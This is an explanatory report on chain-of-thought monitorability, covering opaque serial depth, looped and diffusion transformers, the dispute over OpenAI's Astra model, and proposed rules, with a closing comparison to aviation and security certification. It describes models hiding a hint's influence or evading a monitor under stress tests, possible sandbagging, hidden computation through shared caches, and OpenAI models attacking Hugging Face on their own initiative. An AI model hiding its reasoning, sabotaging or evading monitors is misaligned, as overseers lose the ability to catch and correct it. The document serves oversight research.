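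The last figure assumes all 48 steps. The model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would reduce it to about a third.

To test whether the blended lists are readable, Engels and colleagues kept only the tokens with a probability of at least 3% and spread the remaining probability evenly over all the others. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. They then examined the kept tokens on 800 prompts from real users. Even in the earliest steps, more than 85% of these tokens were the same as, or similar to, a token that ended up in that position or within ten places of it.

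This is good evidence that the lists mostly carry guesses about the final text, but weaker evidence that they carry nothing else. Up to 15% of the early tokens fitted none of the categories, and the discarded information could have mattered on a few problems without changing the average score.

Readable states also don't show how the model got from one to the next. In one example, Engels and colleagues asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told the model to answer before giving its reasoning. It first wrote 9, then filled in the reasoning further along, and then changed the answer to 8. In another, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to calculate later numbers, and only then replaced it. A monitor that reads only the finished text would miss the 3 used in the calculation.

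DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 scored about the same in existing tests of monitorability. But DiffusionGemma's answers in those tests were many blocks long, and it writes its blocks in order, much as an ordinary model writes tokens, so the tests give little information about reasoning within a single block.

Sheffield and colleagues count DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model because its blended lists are not tokens and so fail the second condition. They doubt that methods for interpreting such lists will keep working as models grow. They and Brown-Cohen and colleagues could agree on every detail of DiffusionGemma's design and still report depths that differ by a factor of 26. The two groups also disagree about ordinary language models that feed themselves blends of tokens instead of single tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider these blends readable because they still consist of familiar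 tokens.

### Changing depth in the same model

A high opaque serial depth gives a model room to hide its reasoning, but the model might not use it. Researchers can test this with looped transformers, because adding loops increases the depth without adding weights. Most looped models run a fixed number of loops, but ByteDance's Ouro models let users change the number. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) ran two Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights, at four (the default), six and eight loops.

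They used eight tasks whose prompts contained a hint. In five, the hint was the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three, it was an extra condition that the model should take into account. A separate language model then judged from the chain of thought whether the first model acknowledged relying on the hint. The researchers also ran two stress tests, telling the model to hide the hint's influence in one and to avoid detection by a monitor in the other.

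The score allows for answers that the model could have found without the hint. Suppose the model answers a question correctly in 25% of attempts without the hint and 100% with it. At least 75% of its correct answers with the hint depend on it. If the monitor detects reliance on the hint in half of all correct answers, the score is 50/75, or 67%. A detection rate of 75% or more would score 100%.

The scores when the prompt told the model to hide the hint's influence were as follows:

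| Task | 1.4B, four loops | 1.4B, eight loops | 2.6B, four loops | 2.6B, eight loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 78% | 42% | 74% | 58% |
| Science | 41% | 24% | 52% | 44% |
| Engineering | 54% | 44% | 47% | 43% |
| Health | 39% | 59% | 39% | 33% |
| Safety | 10% | 9% | 20% | 20% |
| Law | 93% | 95% | 93% | 90% |
| Knowledge | 92% | 89% | 94% | 92% |
| Preference | 99% | 99% | 96% | 97% |

More loops made the models harder to monitor on logic, science and engineering, but not consistently on the other tasks. The smaller model became much easier to monitor on health questions. In the larger model, the logic, science and engineering scores all rose slightly at six loops before falling at eight, so the decline wasn't steady. The larger model's science score fell from 66% to 50% even when it wasn't instructed to hide anything.

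In examples from the three affected tasks, the models with more loops tended to present the user's guess as a check on their own work or not to mention it. They may have done more of the reasoning internally, or they may have been better at following the instruction to hide it. Wang and colleagues did not establish the mechanism.

They did test some simpler explanations. To make the three depths comparable, they scored only questions on which the hint helped at all three. The models' accuracy stayed about the same on most tasks, and the chains of thought did not become systematically shorter. Across 32 comparisons (eight tasks, two models and two stress tests), changes in monitorability did not correlate significantly with changes in accuracy (−0.13) or length (0.25). With so few comparisons, they could have missed a modest relationship.

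The experiment also shows that models of similar depth can perform very differently. The smaller Ouro model has 24 layers and the larger one has 48, so eight loops of the first and four loops of the second both run 192 layers in sequence. At that depth, the smaller model scored 42% on logic and the larger one 74%. These scores cover different sets of questions, but a gap that large suggests that something besides depth strongly affects performance.

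Wang and colleagues also compared a looped model from another developer, Nanbeige4.2-3B, with six ordinary models. Without a stress test, Nanbeige's average score was 81%, against 66 to 77% for the others. The models' training differed in many ways, so this is weak evidence about looping in general. It also doesn't contradict the theory, because Nanbeige passes its data through 22 layers twice, which makes 44 layers in a row, about as many as some of the ordinary models have. A rule against looped transformers would forbid this model but allow an ordinary one of the same depth.

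### How the number can mislead

The choice of gates changes the measured depth. Gemma 3 1B has a depth of 4,490 with the gates that Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow, but 1,954 with the more powerful gates of Sheffield and colleagues, which can combine several simple operations into one. A limit of 3,000 would therefore forbid the model only with the first set of gates. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies report depth as a multiple of the figure for a publicly known model, calculated in the same way.

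Even with fixed gates, a high figure can come from computation that couldn't hide anything. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open model, has 61 layers, and each one twice repeats a small balancing calculation until the numbers settle. Each of these calculations adds about 100 to the depth, for a total of

$$61 \times 2 \times 100 = 12{,}200.$$

But each works on only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it can't carry out a plan. Sheffield and colleagues call the resulting high score a flaw in their definition. Gates that accept 256-bit numbers could do a whole balancing calculation in one step, but a bigger table of numbers would bring the problem back. The researchers would prefer a future version that gives less weight to paths with very little computation.

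The automatic tool introduces errors of its own. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used it on a mixture-of-experts model and got a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They inferred that mixtures probably have less depth than dense models. However, their mixture had 28 layers to Gemma's 48, and they ran it on much shorter texts. In the DiffusionGemma study, the tool gave the opposite ranking, with 21,235 for a Gemma 4 mixture and 13,750 for a larger dense model. Engels and colleagues explain that the tool counts a step that sorts tokens by expert and then restores their order. Programmers include this step for speed, and a shallower circuit could do without it.

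Errors in the other direction are more dangerous, because they make a model look easier to oversee than it is. One could arise from the cache, where a transformer saves its results for earlier tokens so that it needn't recompute them. In a typical looped transformer, the first loop for a new token uses only what the first loop saved for earlier tokens, and likewise for the other loops. Suppose that a designer saves memory by giving ten loops only five storage slots to share:

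1. For the first token, loop 6 overwrites the result that loop 1 had saved.
2. For the second token, loop 1 looks in that slot and finds the result from loop 6.
3. The second token's own loops build on that result, and its loop 6 saves the outcome in the same slot.
4. Loop 1 of the third token picks it up, and the chain continues.

Each new token makes the chain about five loops longer. After 1,000 tokens it could be about 5,000 loops long, although no token went through more than ten. The text written in those tokens could be meaningless filler. So in this design, unlike in ordinary transformers, information can return to earlier layers without going through the chain of thought. Sheffield and colleagues note that depth grows in proportion to the number of tokens with this kind of shared cache, which a 2025 paper on looped transformers proposed. An inspector could not detect this growth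 from the number of loops alone.

A model can also become harder to oversee without any change in depth. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers, however it reaches them, so its chain of thought may drift away from ordinary language. By design, NLS depth does not measure this drift, and the tokens still count as natural-language-rooted even if nobody can understand them. A low-depth model could learn a private code by imitating the written reasoning of a high-depth one.

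Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want a figure that developers can calculate before training a model. They considered requiring the text to stay legible, but developers might then train models to write reasoning that looks clear but doesn't reflect how the models reach their answers. Another option is to reword the chain of thought without changing its meaning. If the model still performs as well, it probably wasn't relying on hidden meanings in the exact wording. But this test also requires a trained model.

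### A general property that depends on the blueprint

Opaque serial depth applies to any computation, including a hand-written program. Once someone has chosen the readable points, it depends only on how the values at those points depend on one another. For instance, extra loops that change nothing add no depth, because a circuit without them computes the same function. In this respect, the measure is more like the formal theory's behavioural properties than a rule about layers.

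In practice, nobody can determine opaque serial depth from a model's behaviour. A black-box tester could give a model problems that need many sequential steps and tell it to answer without writing anything down. This measures what the model can do silently, which is closer to what overseers worry about. But the result depends on how much of its ability the model uses and how well the tester elicits it, and it can't give an upper limit on depth, which has to come from the design. Under the stricter definition, finding that limit also requires the training history, so two models with identical weights could in principle have different depths.

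Suppose a standard limited NLS depth to 10,000. The rule wouldn't mention transformers, and it would still make sense if developers stopped using them. The 60-layer model would pass at 5,160 but would fail if its developer looped the layers four times. Unless the standard allowed exceptions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would also fail, largely because of its balancing calculations. To enforce the limit, an inspector would need to know the number of layers and loops, how the cache works, what passes between steps and how the developer trained the model. A pass would establish only that the model has to put long reasoning into tokens. Other tests would have to show whether people can understand those tokens.

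## The 2026 dispute over OpenAI's Astra model: rules on outcomes or rules on architecture

A limit on opaque serial depth is an *architecture-based rule* because it restricts how developers may build a model. An *outcome-based rule* would require only that overseers can catch the model if it misbehaves, and would leave the design to the developer. Safety researchers were already arguing about which kind to adopt when a September 2026 news report about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave them a real case.

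### The report and OpenAI's reply

At the start of the month, Amir Efrati of the technology publication The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth, which would make it a looped transformer. A person with knowledge of Astra's development told Efrati that the technique improved the model's performance but would make Astra and models like it reveal less of their thinking. Efrati added that this wasn't necessarily a significant problem in Astra. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the article in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

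Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now runs an AI standards nonprofit, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be "violating one of the few redlines" in the industry. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* that other experts were less worried about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might copy the technique and take it further. Readable reasoning had recently proved useful to investigators, who relied largely on chains of thought to piece together what happened when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative in July.

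The red line was informal. The 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues is the nearest thing to a written version, and it recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability but doesn't forbid any design. Its authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several of the people who criticised OpenAI over Astra.

Pachocki replied about four hours after the story appeared. He wrote that the depth of the "computation graph" of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". He said he wanted to prevent confused reporting from starting a race towards models that nobody can monitor.

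OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests and reports a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. Most of the decrease came from shorter chains of thought that left out the evidence a monitor needed, and much of the gap closed when Astra wrote more. A monitor given only the model's actions did better on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but one given everything generally did worse.

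OpenAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute also measured two abilities that could make a model harder to monitor. The first is *controllability*, or how well the model follows instructions about what its chain of thought should look like. The second is how hard a problem the model can solve without writing any reasoning. They expressed this as the time a person would need for problems that the model gets right half the time.

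| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Controllability, OpenAI's test (chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Controllability, the institute's test | 48% | 93% |
| Mathematics problems solved without written reasoning, the institute's test | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The institute warned that the last figure for Astra might be too high because some of the problems could have been in its training data.

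### What OpenAI has and hasn't confirmed

OpenAI has confirmed the decline in monitorability but has been less clear about the design. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible, but Pachocki's post doesn't mention loops. Two months later, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) said that OpenAI had still not "categorically confirmed" that Astra is a looped transformer.

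Pachocki is in a position to know Astra's depth, but he compared it with GPT-4's without giving a figure for either model. The monitorability tests compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, so outsiders can't tell how much the depth changed between the two models OpenAI tested. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research pointed out that Pachocki's statement would also be true if Astra had an adjustable number of loops that OpenAI had set low for now. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a forum post that reviews the evidence, guesses that Astra uses three or four loops.

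It is also unclear whether a factor of two is small. The post cites experiments on open models in which increasing the number of layers by a factor of 1.3 went with a doubling of the time horizon for problems solved without written reasoning. At that rate, doubling the layers would multiply the horizon by

$$2^{\ln 2 / \ln 1.3} \approx 6.2.$$

This is a rough guide at best, because the experiments had several confounding factors and repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones. But it shows that "within a factor of two" needn't mean "about the same". Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute asked experts on circuit complexity about such limits, and they told him that a limit on depth achieves little unless it is very low.

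However, according to the post, there is no reason to expect a looped model to be harder to monitor than an ordinary one of the same depth. The post's greater concern is about future models. Making an ordinary transformer deeper slows all of its training, but a developer might train a looped model with few loops, using little compute, and add more afterwards.

### Why monitorability fell

OpenAI writes in the system card that it is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain the rise in controllability, and "fairly confident" that significant direct pressure on the chain of thought doesn't either. Neither statement covers the separate jump in what Astra can do without writing out its reasoning, which is the change that extra depth would most directly produce. Tomek Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, claimed more broadly on social media that the whole drop in monitorability came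 from a jump in intelligence, not from architecture.

Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, an essay published three days after the release, writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing". He gives these reasons:

- Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges in training, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning itself unsupervised.
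- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better initial training makes them much more capable without any written reasoning.

Mowshowitz doubts that greater capability is the whole explanation. Based on Astra's general ability, he would have expected it to solve five-to-nine-minute problems without writing, well short of 30.9 minutes. He also notes that controllability rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, whereas an earlier OpenAI study found that it falls as models get more training after the initial stage. He suggests that OpenAI might have accidentally put pressure on the chain of thought, that the training data might now include many descriptions of AI companies monitoring their models, or that the loops might matter more than OpenAI thinks.

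His estimate rests on a trend through a few models, and it is weaker still because the test may have been contaminated. The reversal is better evidence that something about the training or the model changed, but it doesn't show what. To isolate the effect of the loops, someone would have to train a second Astra without them and keep everything else the same. No such comparison is public, and the cause of the decline is unknown.

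### Hubinger's outcome-based rule

The debate about rules began before Astra, with a forum post by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*. "Neuralese" is a nickname for latent reasoning. Hubinger says the most important argument in AI companies' risk reports on their own models is that current models can't carry out sophisticated sabotage without getting caught, and that this argument depends heavily on readable chains of thought. He thinks latent reasoning is bad almost entirely because it could make sabotage easier to hide.

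Hubinger therefore proposes that companies agree to use a model internally only if it fails to complete difficult sabotage tasks without being caught by a monitor, even when testers try hard to draw out that ability. The monitor may use any technique the company uses in practice, including tools that read the model's internal numbers. The tests measure what the model could do if it tried, not whether it would choose to. He suggests starting with a joint statement from the companies instead of a full ban.

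The proposal does not prescribe a design, and Hubinger hopes this will let both sides accept it. People who believe latent reasoning is harmless, because better tools will make it readable, can prove it by passing the tests. A company whose model fails can improve its monitoring or undo whatever made the model harder to monitor. If written reasoning stops being informative for some other reason, the rule pushes companies towards other methods of oversight.

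One supporter adds that the rule would also cover ordinary scaling, which a ban on latent reasoning would not. Larger models do more computation per token, so they can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, even if nobody changes the design or puts training pressure on the chain of thought.

Some OpenAI staff took a similar view during the Astra dispute. An employee who posts under the name roon wrote that monitorability "is the invariant that must be preserved", and predicted that tools for reading a model's internals would outperform chain-of-thought monitoring within a year. Greenblatt replied that he didn't expect such tools to work well by then. If Greenblatt is right, a company whose model failed Hubinger's tests would have few ways to pass them besides making the model's reasoning readable again.

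### Why some want to decide before training

Several replies to Hubinger favour a rule on architecture. The main argument is about timing:

1. A company finds out whether its model passes only after it has trained the model, when many people have worked hard on it and the company has strong reasons to use it.
2. The results are open to dispute. People can disagree about how hard the testers should have tried, and about how closely the tests resemble real use.
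3. If the model fails, the company can say that it has improved its monitoring, and people then have to argue about whether the improvement is enough.
4. Undoing a change of architecture means repeating an extremely expensive training run. The company is more likely to try a partial fix, such as a little extra training, and to argue that this is sufficient.

The same argument recurs with each new model, and the pressure always favours deployment. An architecture-based rule would settle it before the company pays to build the model, because an engineer can tell without running any test whether a planned model passes internal numbers from step to step.

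The critics also point out that sabotage tests cover only the behaviours somebody thought to look for. People who read chains of thought sometimes learn things about a model that no test was measuring, and a company could lose this information without any change in its test scores. Some researchers also think latent reasoning makes a model more likely to scheme in the first place, a risk that Hubinger's rule doesn't address.

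A defender of the outcome-based rule answered that it is easier to get a company to drop a new design once there is clear evidence of harm. The critics agreed that evidence would help but doubted it would arrive in time. A new architecture might make little difference at first but speed up the growth of unwritten reasoning from one model to the next. Suppose today's models can solve four-minute problems without writing out their reasoning, and each generation multiplies this time by 1.5 with the old design and by 2 with the new one. After one generation the figures are 6 and 8 minutes, a gap that testers could put down to chance. After four generations they are about 20 and 64 minutes, and by then the company may have built its research and products around the new design.

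### What a ban on designs could miss

The timing argument holds only if the rule names the right designs. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several possible reasons for a loss of monitorability, including pressure from monitors during training, accidental use of the chain of thought in grading, and latent reasoning. To these it adds training that rewards the wrong thing. A ban on architectures would prevent only latent reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* had also warned that monitorability could be fragile to changes in training, data and scale.

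*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes extra training that substantially restored monitorability in test models whose chains of thought had become less informative, for example because of compression or direct pressure from a monitor. A company would get credit for this improvement under an outcome-based rule, but not under a rule about architecture.

A ban could also forbid something harmless. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who strongly supports readable reasoning, said he wasn't too worried about a model with twice the effective layers of GPT-4, though he feared a slippery slope to many more loops. One participant in the discussion of Hubinger's post proposed a narrower target, architectures whose serial depth can grow without limit. People call these "neuralese", but they also use the word for written reasoning that drifts away from ordinary language. The participant thought the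 drift was certain to be a problem, and that unlimited depth was less likely to be one, at perhaps 25%, but could become much more dangerous. Unlimited depth also has an exact mathematical definition, so a rule could ban it.

If the reports are right, a ban on looped transformers would have stopped Astra. If OpenAI is also right about the cause, the company could have trained a version without loops that was just as hard to monitor, and the ban would have allowed it. A limit of twice GPT-4's depth would have allowed Astra and done nothing about the decline.

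Under Hubinger's rule, the answer depends on which monitor and which tasks count. In OpenAI's main sabotage test, a specialised monitor that saw both reasoning and actions caught nearly every attempt. The company's regular monitoring system sometimes failed to give an attempt the highest priority, the level that alerts the security team. OpenAI also concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra deliberately doing badly on a test. A company that wanted to deploy Astra could cite the first result, and a critic the other two. The replies to Hubinger predicted this kind of dispute. The public first saw the evidence on the day of release.

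OpenAI promises in the system card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways of showing that a model is aligned. It doesn't say what the limit is, so nobody outside the company could tell whether a future model had crossed it.

### Proposals between the two

The two kinds of rule can be combined. One of Hubinger's critics suggested adopting both, so that the restriction on architecture would somewhat reduce reliance on the tests. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind make a related proposal, which Davies and Bearman summarise. Developers would keep transparent architectures by default, through commitments or possibly regulation, and any developer who wanted to depart from written reasoning would have to show that this doesn't reduce monitorability. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, so weak evidence would count against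 deployment. The developer would still have to train a model of some size to get the evidence.

Under other proposals, companies would only need to publish information. This would at least settle questions of fact, such as whether Astra has loops. Dean Ball of OpenAI compared the September dispute to people arguing on social media about a public company's finances when they could be reading its audited accounts.

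Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after Astra's release, asks AI companies for three things:

- *Depth.* They would report the range of opaque serial depth across their models and have outsiders verify it. The outsiders wouldn't need to see the designs. They could interview employees, who would also have a way to report false statements.
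- *Test results.* They would share their evidence on monitorability about every six months. Independent experts would see the unredacted results, run experiments of their own and publish what they found.
- *Policy.* They would say which architectures they consider risky, what evidence would clear such a design, and how much monitorability they would give up for better performance.

The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including research prototypes that the company never releases. Including prototypes partly answers the timing argument, because a company can abandon one much more cheaply than a finished model. Redwood Research acknowledges that depth is an incomplete measure of hidden communication, because AI agents could share parts of their internal memory with little increase in depth.

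Davies and Bearman propose five indicators, chosen from 21 candidates. They ask developers to give qualified outsiders access to the raw chains of thought and the relevant details of the architecture. Developers would also publish how readable the reasoning is, how faithfully it reflects the model's computation, how much harmful behaviour escapes the monitor, and how much monitoring improves when it covers the reasoning as well as the actions. They ask for architectural details because a looped model would still write a chain of thought, which could give overseers a false sense of security.

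Davies and Bearman checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already disclose. All three fully reported the monitor's gain from seeing the reasoning, but only partly reported the other four indicators. The companies use different definitions and tests, so outsiders can't easily compare their results. Davies and Bearman deliberately don't prescribe particular tests, which makes the indicators harder to game but doesn't make the results easier to compare. Most of the indicators also depend on the system's architecture, because they assume the model writes out its reasoning.

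Publication alone may not change what companies do. OpenAI reported Astra's decline prominently, drew heavy criticism and released the model anyway.

| Proposal | What it asks for | When someone can check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's rule | Monitors catch the model in sabotage tests | After training | Behaviours that nobody tested |
| Ban on latent reasoning | No designs of that kind | Before training | Losses from training, data or scale |
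| Shah and Dragan | Readable reasoning, unless the developer shows that a new design is as easy to monitor | Design before training, evidence after | Harms that the evidence doesn't cover |
| Redwood Research | Verified depth, reviewed test results and a published policy | About every six months, including prototypes | Some hidden communication between agents |
| Davies and Bearman | Access for outsiders and measures of monitoring | Every quarter or at each release | A decline that the developer reports but doesn't fix |

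How far governments need to go depends partly on what developers give up to keep a model's reasoning readable. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo call this the "monitorability tax" and compare it with the benefit to society. They consider voluntary agreements, domestic policy and international agreements. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, a forum summary of their work, explains that a treaty might be necessary if governments feared that domestic rules would drive research abroad. Whatever the size of the tax, Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers publish monitorability results, that governments prepare ways to verify compliance, and that outside researchers work on monitoring possible future architectures.

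Nobody can properly measure how much performance companies would lose by limiting latent reasoning until a model that uses it outperforms the best ordinary ones, and estimates for looping vary widely. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones with 50 to 90% less computing power. A commenter on *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reads the paper on Loopie, the largest looped model with published details, as showing a speed gain of about 30%. The post also includes a literature survey, written by a language model, in which the number of loops falls as models get bigger, from an average of 32 in a model with 3.5 billion weights to two in Loopie, which has 20 billion. If that pattern holds, companies would give up little by accepting a low limit on depth today, but much more once one of them had found a way to make deep looping worthwhile.

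## Standards written to fit any design: security certification, aviation and nuclear power

Long before the Astra dispute, governments had to choose between regulating outcomes and regulating designs. In IT security, aviation and nuclear power, they have tried to write safety standards that also fit products nobody had designed yet.

### Common Criteria

The Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. Several governments developed them in the 1990s so that vendors wouldn't need a separate evaluation in every country. Under the standard, a document called a *Protection Profile* states what buyers need from a type of product, independently of any implementation. A second document, the *Security Target*, states what a particular product does, and a laboratory evaluates the product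 against it.

Both documents draw their requirements from a shared catalogue whose entries contain blanks. The requirement that limits password guessing on a router shows how this works:

1. The threat is that an attacker gains control of the router by guessing an administrator's password.
2. The catalogue has an entry for failed logins. The product must detect when a certain number have occurred and then take a certain action. The entry leaves both the number and the action blank.
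3. The profile for network devices fills in part of this. It covers remote logins by administrators, who must be able to set the limit themselves. The device must then lock the administrator out, either for a set time or until another administrator steps in.
4. A router company completes the entry in its Security Target, for example with a limit of between 3 and 10 attempts and a lockout of 15 minutes. It also describes how the router counts the attempts.
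5. The laboratory reads that description, enters wrong passwords until it reaches the limit, and checks that the correct password no longer works.

Nothing before step 4 depends on how the router works inside. But the profile assumes a device with administrators and passwords, so it is neutral only among network devices.

A certificate shows only that a product met its Security Target under the assumptions stated in that target. Windows 2000 passed in 2002 against a profile that assumed well-managed users with no hostile intent and covered only accidental or casual attempts to break in. Its certificate was therefore weak evidence that it could resist determined attackers on the internet.

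Evaluators have also missed serious flaws within the scope of their work. In 2017, researchers at Masaryk University and elsewhere found that a code library in Infineon's security chips generated encryption keys so weak that an attacker could work out a private key from the public one. Certified chips contained the library, and the flaw affected roughly 750,000 Estonian identity cards. In 2024, Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab found another flaw in Infineon's code. The duration of one step in producing a signature varied, which let someone with physical access to the chip recover its secret key. By Roche's count, the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels.

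Nobody knows how many flaws these products would have had without certification, so these cases don't show that it is useless. The US Government Accountability Office reviewed the American scheme in 2006 and found that evaluations had exposed some flaws, which vendors then fixed. It also found that the scheme's overall effectiveness was hard to document because the scheme lacked performance measures.

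### Three properties instead of a process

Developers of aircraft software normally get approval by following a prescribed development process, which is stricter when the consequences of failure are worse. Level A, the strictest, covers functions whose failure could be catastrophic. Much of this process depends on engineers writing the software line by line, so it fits neural networks badly.

The *Overarching Properties* are an alternative that asks what is true of the finished product. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, report that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA are considering them as a basis for approving software that existing standards can't handle. A product is acceptable if it has all three:

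- *Intent*: the behaviour that the developers have defined is correct and complete, compared with the behaviour people want.
- *Correctness*: the product behaves as defined under foreseeable operating conditions.
- *Innocuity*: any part of the product that the defined behaviour doesn't require has no unacceptable impact.

In Jackson and Zave's terms, intent links the specification to the requirement, and correctness links the machine to the specification. Innocuity covers whatever else is in the machine. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a program that needs only a library's trigonometric functions but includes the whole library. None of the three definitions refers to a particular kind of design.

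### A neural network on the runway

Paul and colleagues, most of whom work for General Electric's successor companies, tried out the properties in a study for the FAA. Their hypothetical system keeps an aircraft on the centre line of the runway after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and both wings each feed a separate neural network, which estimates the aircraft's distance and angle from the centre line. A filter in front of each network rejects images unlike those the network was trained on. A flight management computer combines the three estimates and instructs the autopilot.

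The network is tiny and reads images shrunk to 8 by 16 grey pixels. Its creators trained it on about 179,000 pictures from a flight simulator. Its average squared error was four to six times as large on night-time images as on morning, afternoon or cloudy ones.

The engineers looked for failures at three levels and listed six, without claiming that the list was complete:

| Level | Nothing comes out | Something wrong comes out |
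|---|---|---|
| Whole system | No steering | Incorrect steering |
| Perception units | No data from any of the three | Dangerously misleading data |
| Neural network | The filter rejects an unfamiliar image | The network misreads a slightly distorted image |

They classed the four failures in the first two rows as catastrophic, which puts the system at level A. They then wrote four requirements:

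| Applies to | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Perception unit | Compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway's centre line during approach and landing |
| Neural network | Compute that angle when it receives a filtered image |
| Training data | Include every known, non-hostile variation in the input that could affect the output under foreseeable conditions |
| Flight management computer | Announce a failure if all three inputs disagree for 10 cycles in a row |

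The first requirement would suit any perception unit, but the third makes sense only for a system that learns from data. In ordinary software, engineers write detailed requirements for the code and trace each part of the code back to them. A network learns its procedure from examples, so Paul and colleagues apply the detailed requirement to the training examples instead. None of the four requirements limits the error in the angle, so a real project would need to add a numerical limit before anyone could test the network against them.

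Innocuity was the hardest property to show. Engineers can look for unneeded code in a conventional program, but they can't point to the part of a network that no requirement calls for. Paul and colleagues therefore argue from failures instead. If engineers have identified every way the component could contribute to harm, and a requirement deals with each one, then no part of it can cause unacceptable harm. This holds only if the list of failures is complete, which Paul and colleagues acknowledge is hard to prove for a system operating in the real world.

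At this point Paul and colleagues had to consider architecture. If the aircraft had only the right-wing camera and its network misjudged an ordinary image, the unit would have no other information about the runway, so no requirement on the unit could make it notice the mistake. They therefore used three units and put the fourth requirement on the computer that receives the units' output. They changed the general argument for innocuity to allow for such requirements on later components. They note that redundancy is only one possible solution, but some other part of the system has to catch the error.

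This solution has gaps. If developers train the three networks on similar images, the networks may make similar mistakes, as the students' programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. If all three agreed on the wrong angle, the system would not announce a failure. When it does announce one, a supervising pilot can take over, but the study also considers landings with no human in control. In those landings, the announcement may only replace incorrect steering with no steering, which is also on the list of catastrophic failures.

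The study shows how to structure the argument for approval but doesn't complete it with evidence for a real aircraft. It also leaves questions open, including how to assign a failure probability to a machine-learning model.

### Safety as a property of the arrangement

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) had already treated safety as a property of a system's architecture. It examines standard ways of combining a part that nobody fully trusts with parts that engineers can verify, and what each arrangement requires of its parts. Co-author Ganesh Pai works at NASA's Ames Research Center for the contractor KBR.

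If a neural network does a job alone, it has to meet every safety requirement for that job. If a simple monitor can disconnect the network, the network no longer has to meet them all by itself. For conventional software, current practice lets developers build the monitor to level A and the complicated function only to level C, two steps lower. The requirement on the whole system stays the same, but the architecture determines how much of it each part must meet.

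It is unclear whether a neural network could qualify for this relief. The monitor would have to detect all of the network's dangerous failures under all operating conditions. A monitor can easily check that a number is within range, but it usually needs another trained model to recognise that a camera image is unlike the training data. A monitor that checks only the output can be designed without understanding the network, but someone still has to define which outputs are safe without knowing the network's input.

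An arrangement can also look safer than it is. In one proposed collision-avoidance system for drones, neural networks, chosen mainly because they save memory and power, handle most situations, and a lookup table takes over where the networks are known to do badly. Only one of the two operates in any given situation, so neither is a backup for the other, though the arrangement resembles a main system with a backup. Fenn and colleagues therefore conclude that both need the full level of assurance.

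Another proposal enlarges the box that a vision system draws around an obstacle, by an amount mathematically proven sufficient to contain the whole object. The proof does not cover obstacles that the network misses, because there is no box to enlarge. Both designs would satisfy a rule that required "a backup" or "a proven safety margin", but meeting that rule would not show whether they are safe.

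### Why a clean test record is not enough

Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that running a finished aircraft system and counting its failures can't show that it meets a neutral top-level requirement, because the allowed failure rate is too low. A catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole operating life of an aircraft type, which may be a billion flights. This comes to about one failure in $10^9$ hours.

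If nothing else is known about it, a system that has run for $n$ hours without failing has only about a 50–50 chance of running for another $n$ without a failure. To support a claim about $10^9$ hours, testers would therefore need to run the system for about $10^9$ hours, or around 115,000 years, without a failure. A thousand copies running in parallel would still take more than a century.

Knowing how a system works can reduce the testing it needs. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical result that applies when engineers have examined the design and are 95% confident that it contains no dangerous faults. In that case, $n$ hours without failure justify expecting about $10n$ more. They also point out that a new aircraft doesn't need evidence for its whole life on the first day. If the first year's flying comes to $10^5$ hours, $10^4$ hours of testing is enough to begin with, and ten copies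 could complete that in six weeks. The first year's flights then provide evidence for the second, when more aircraft are in service.

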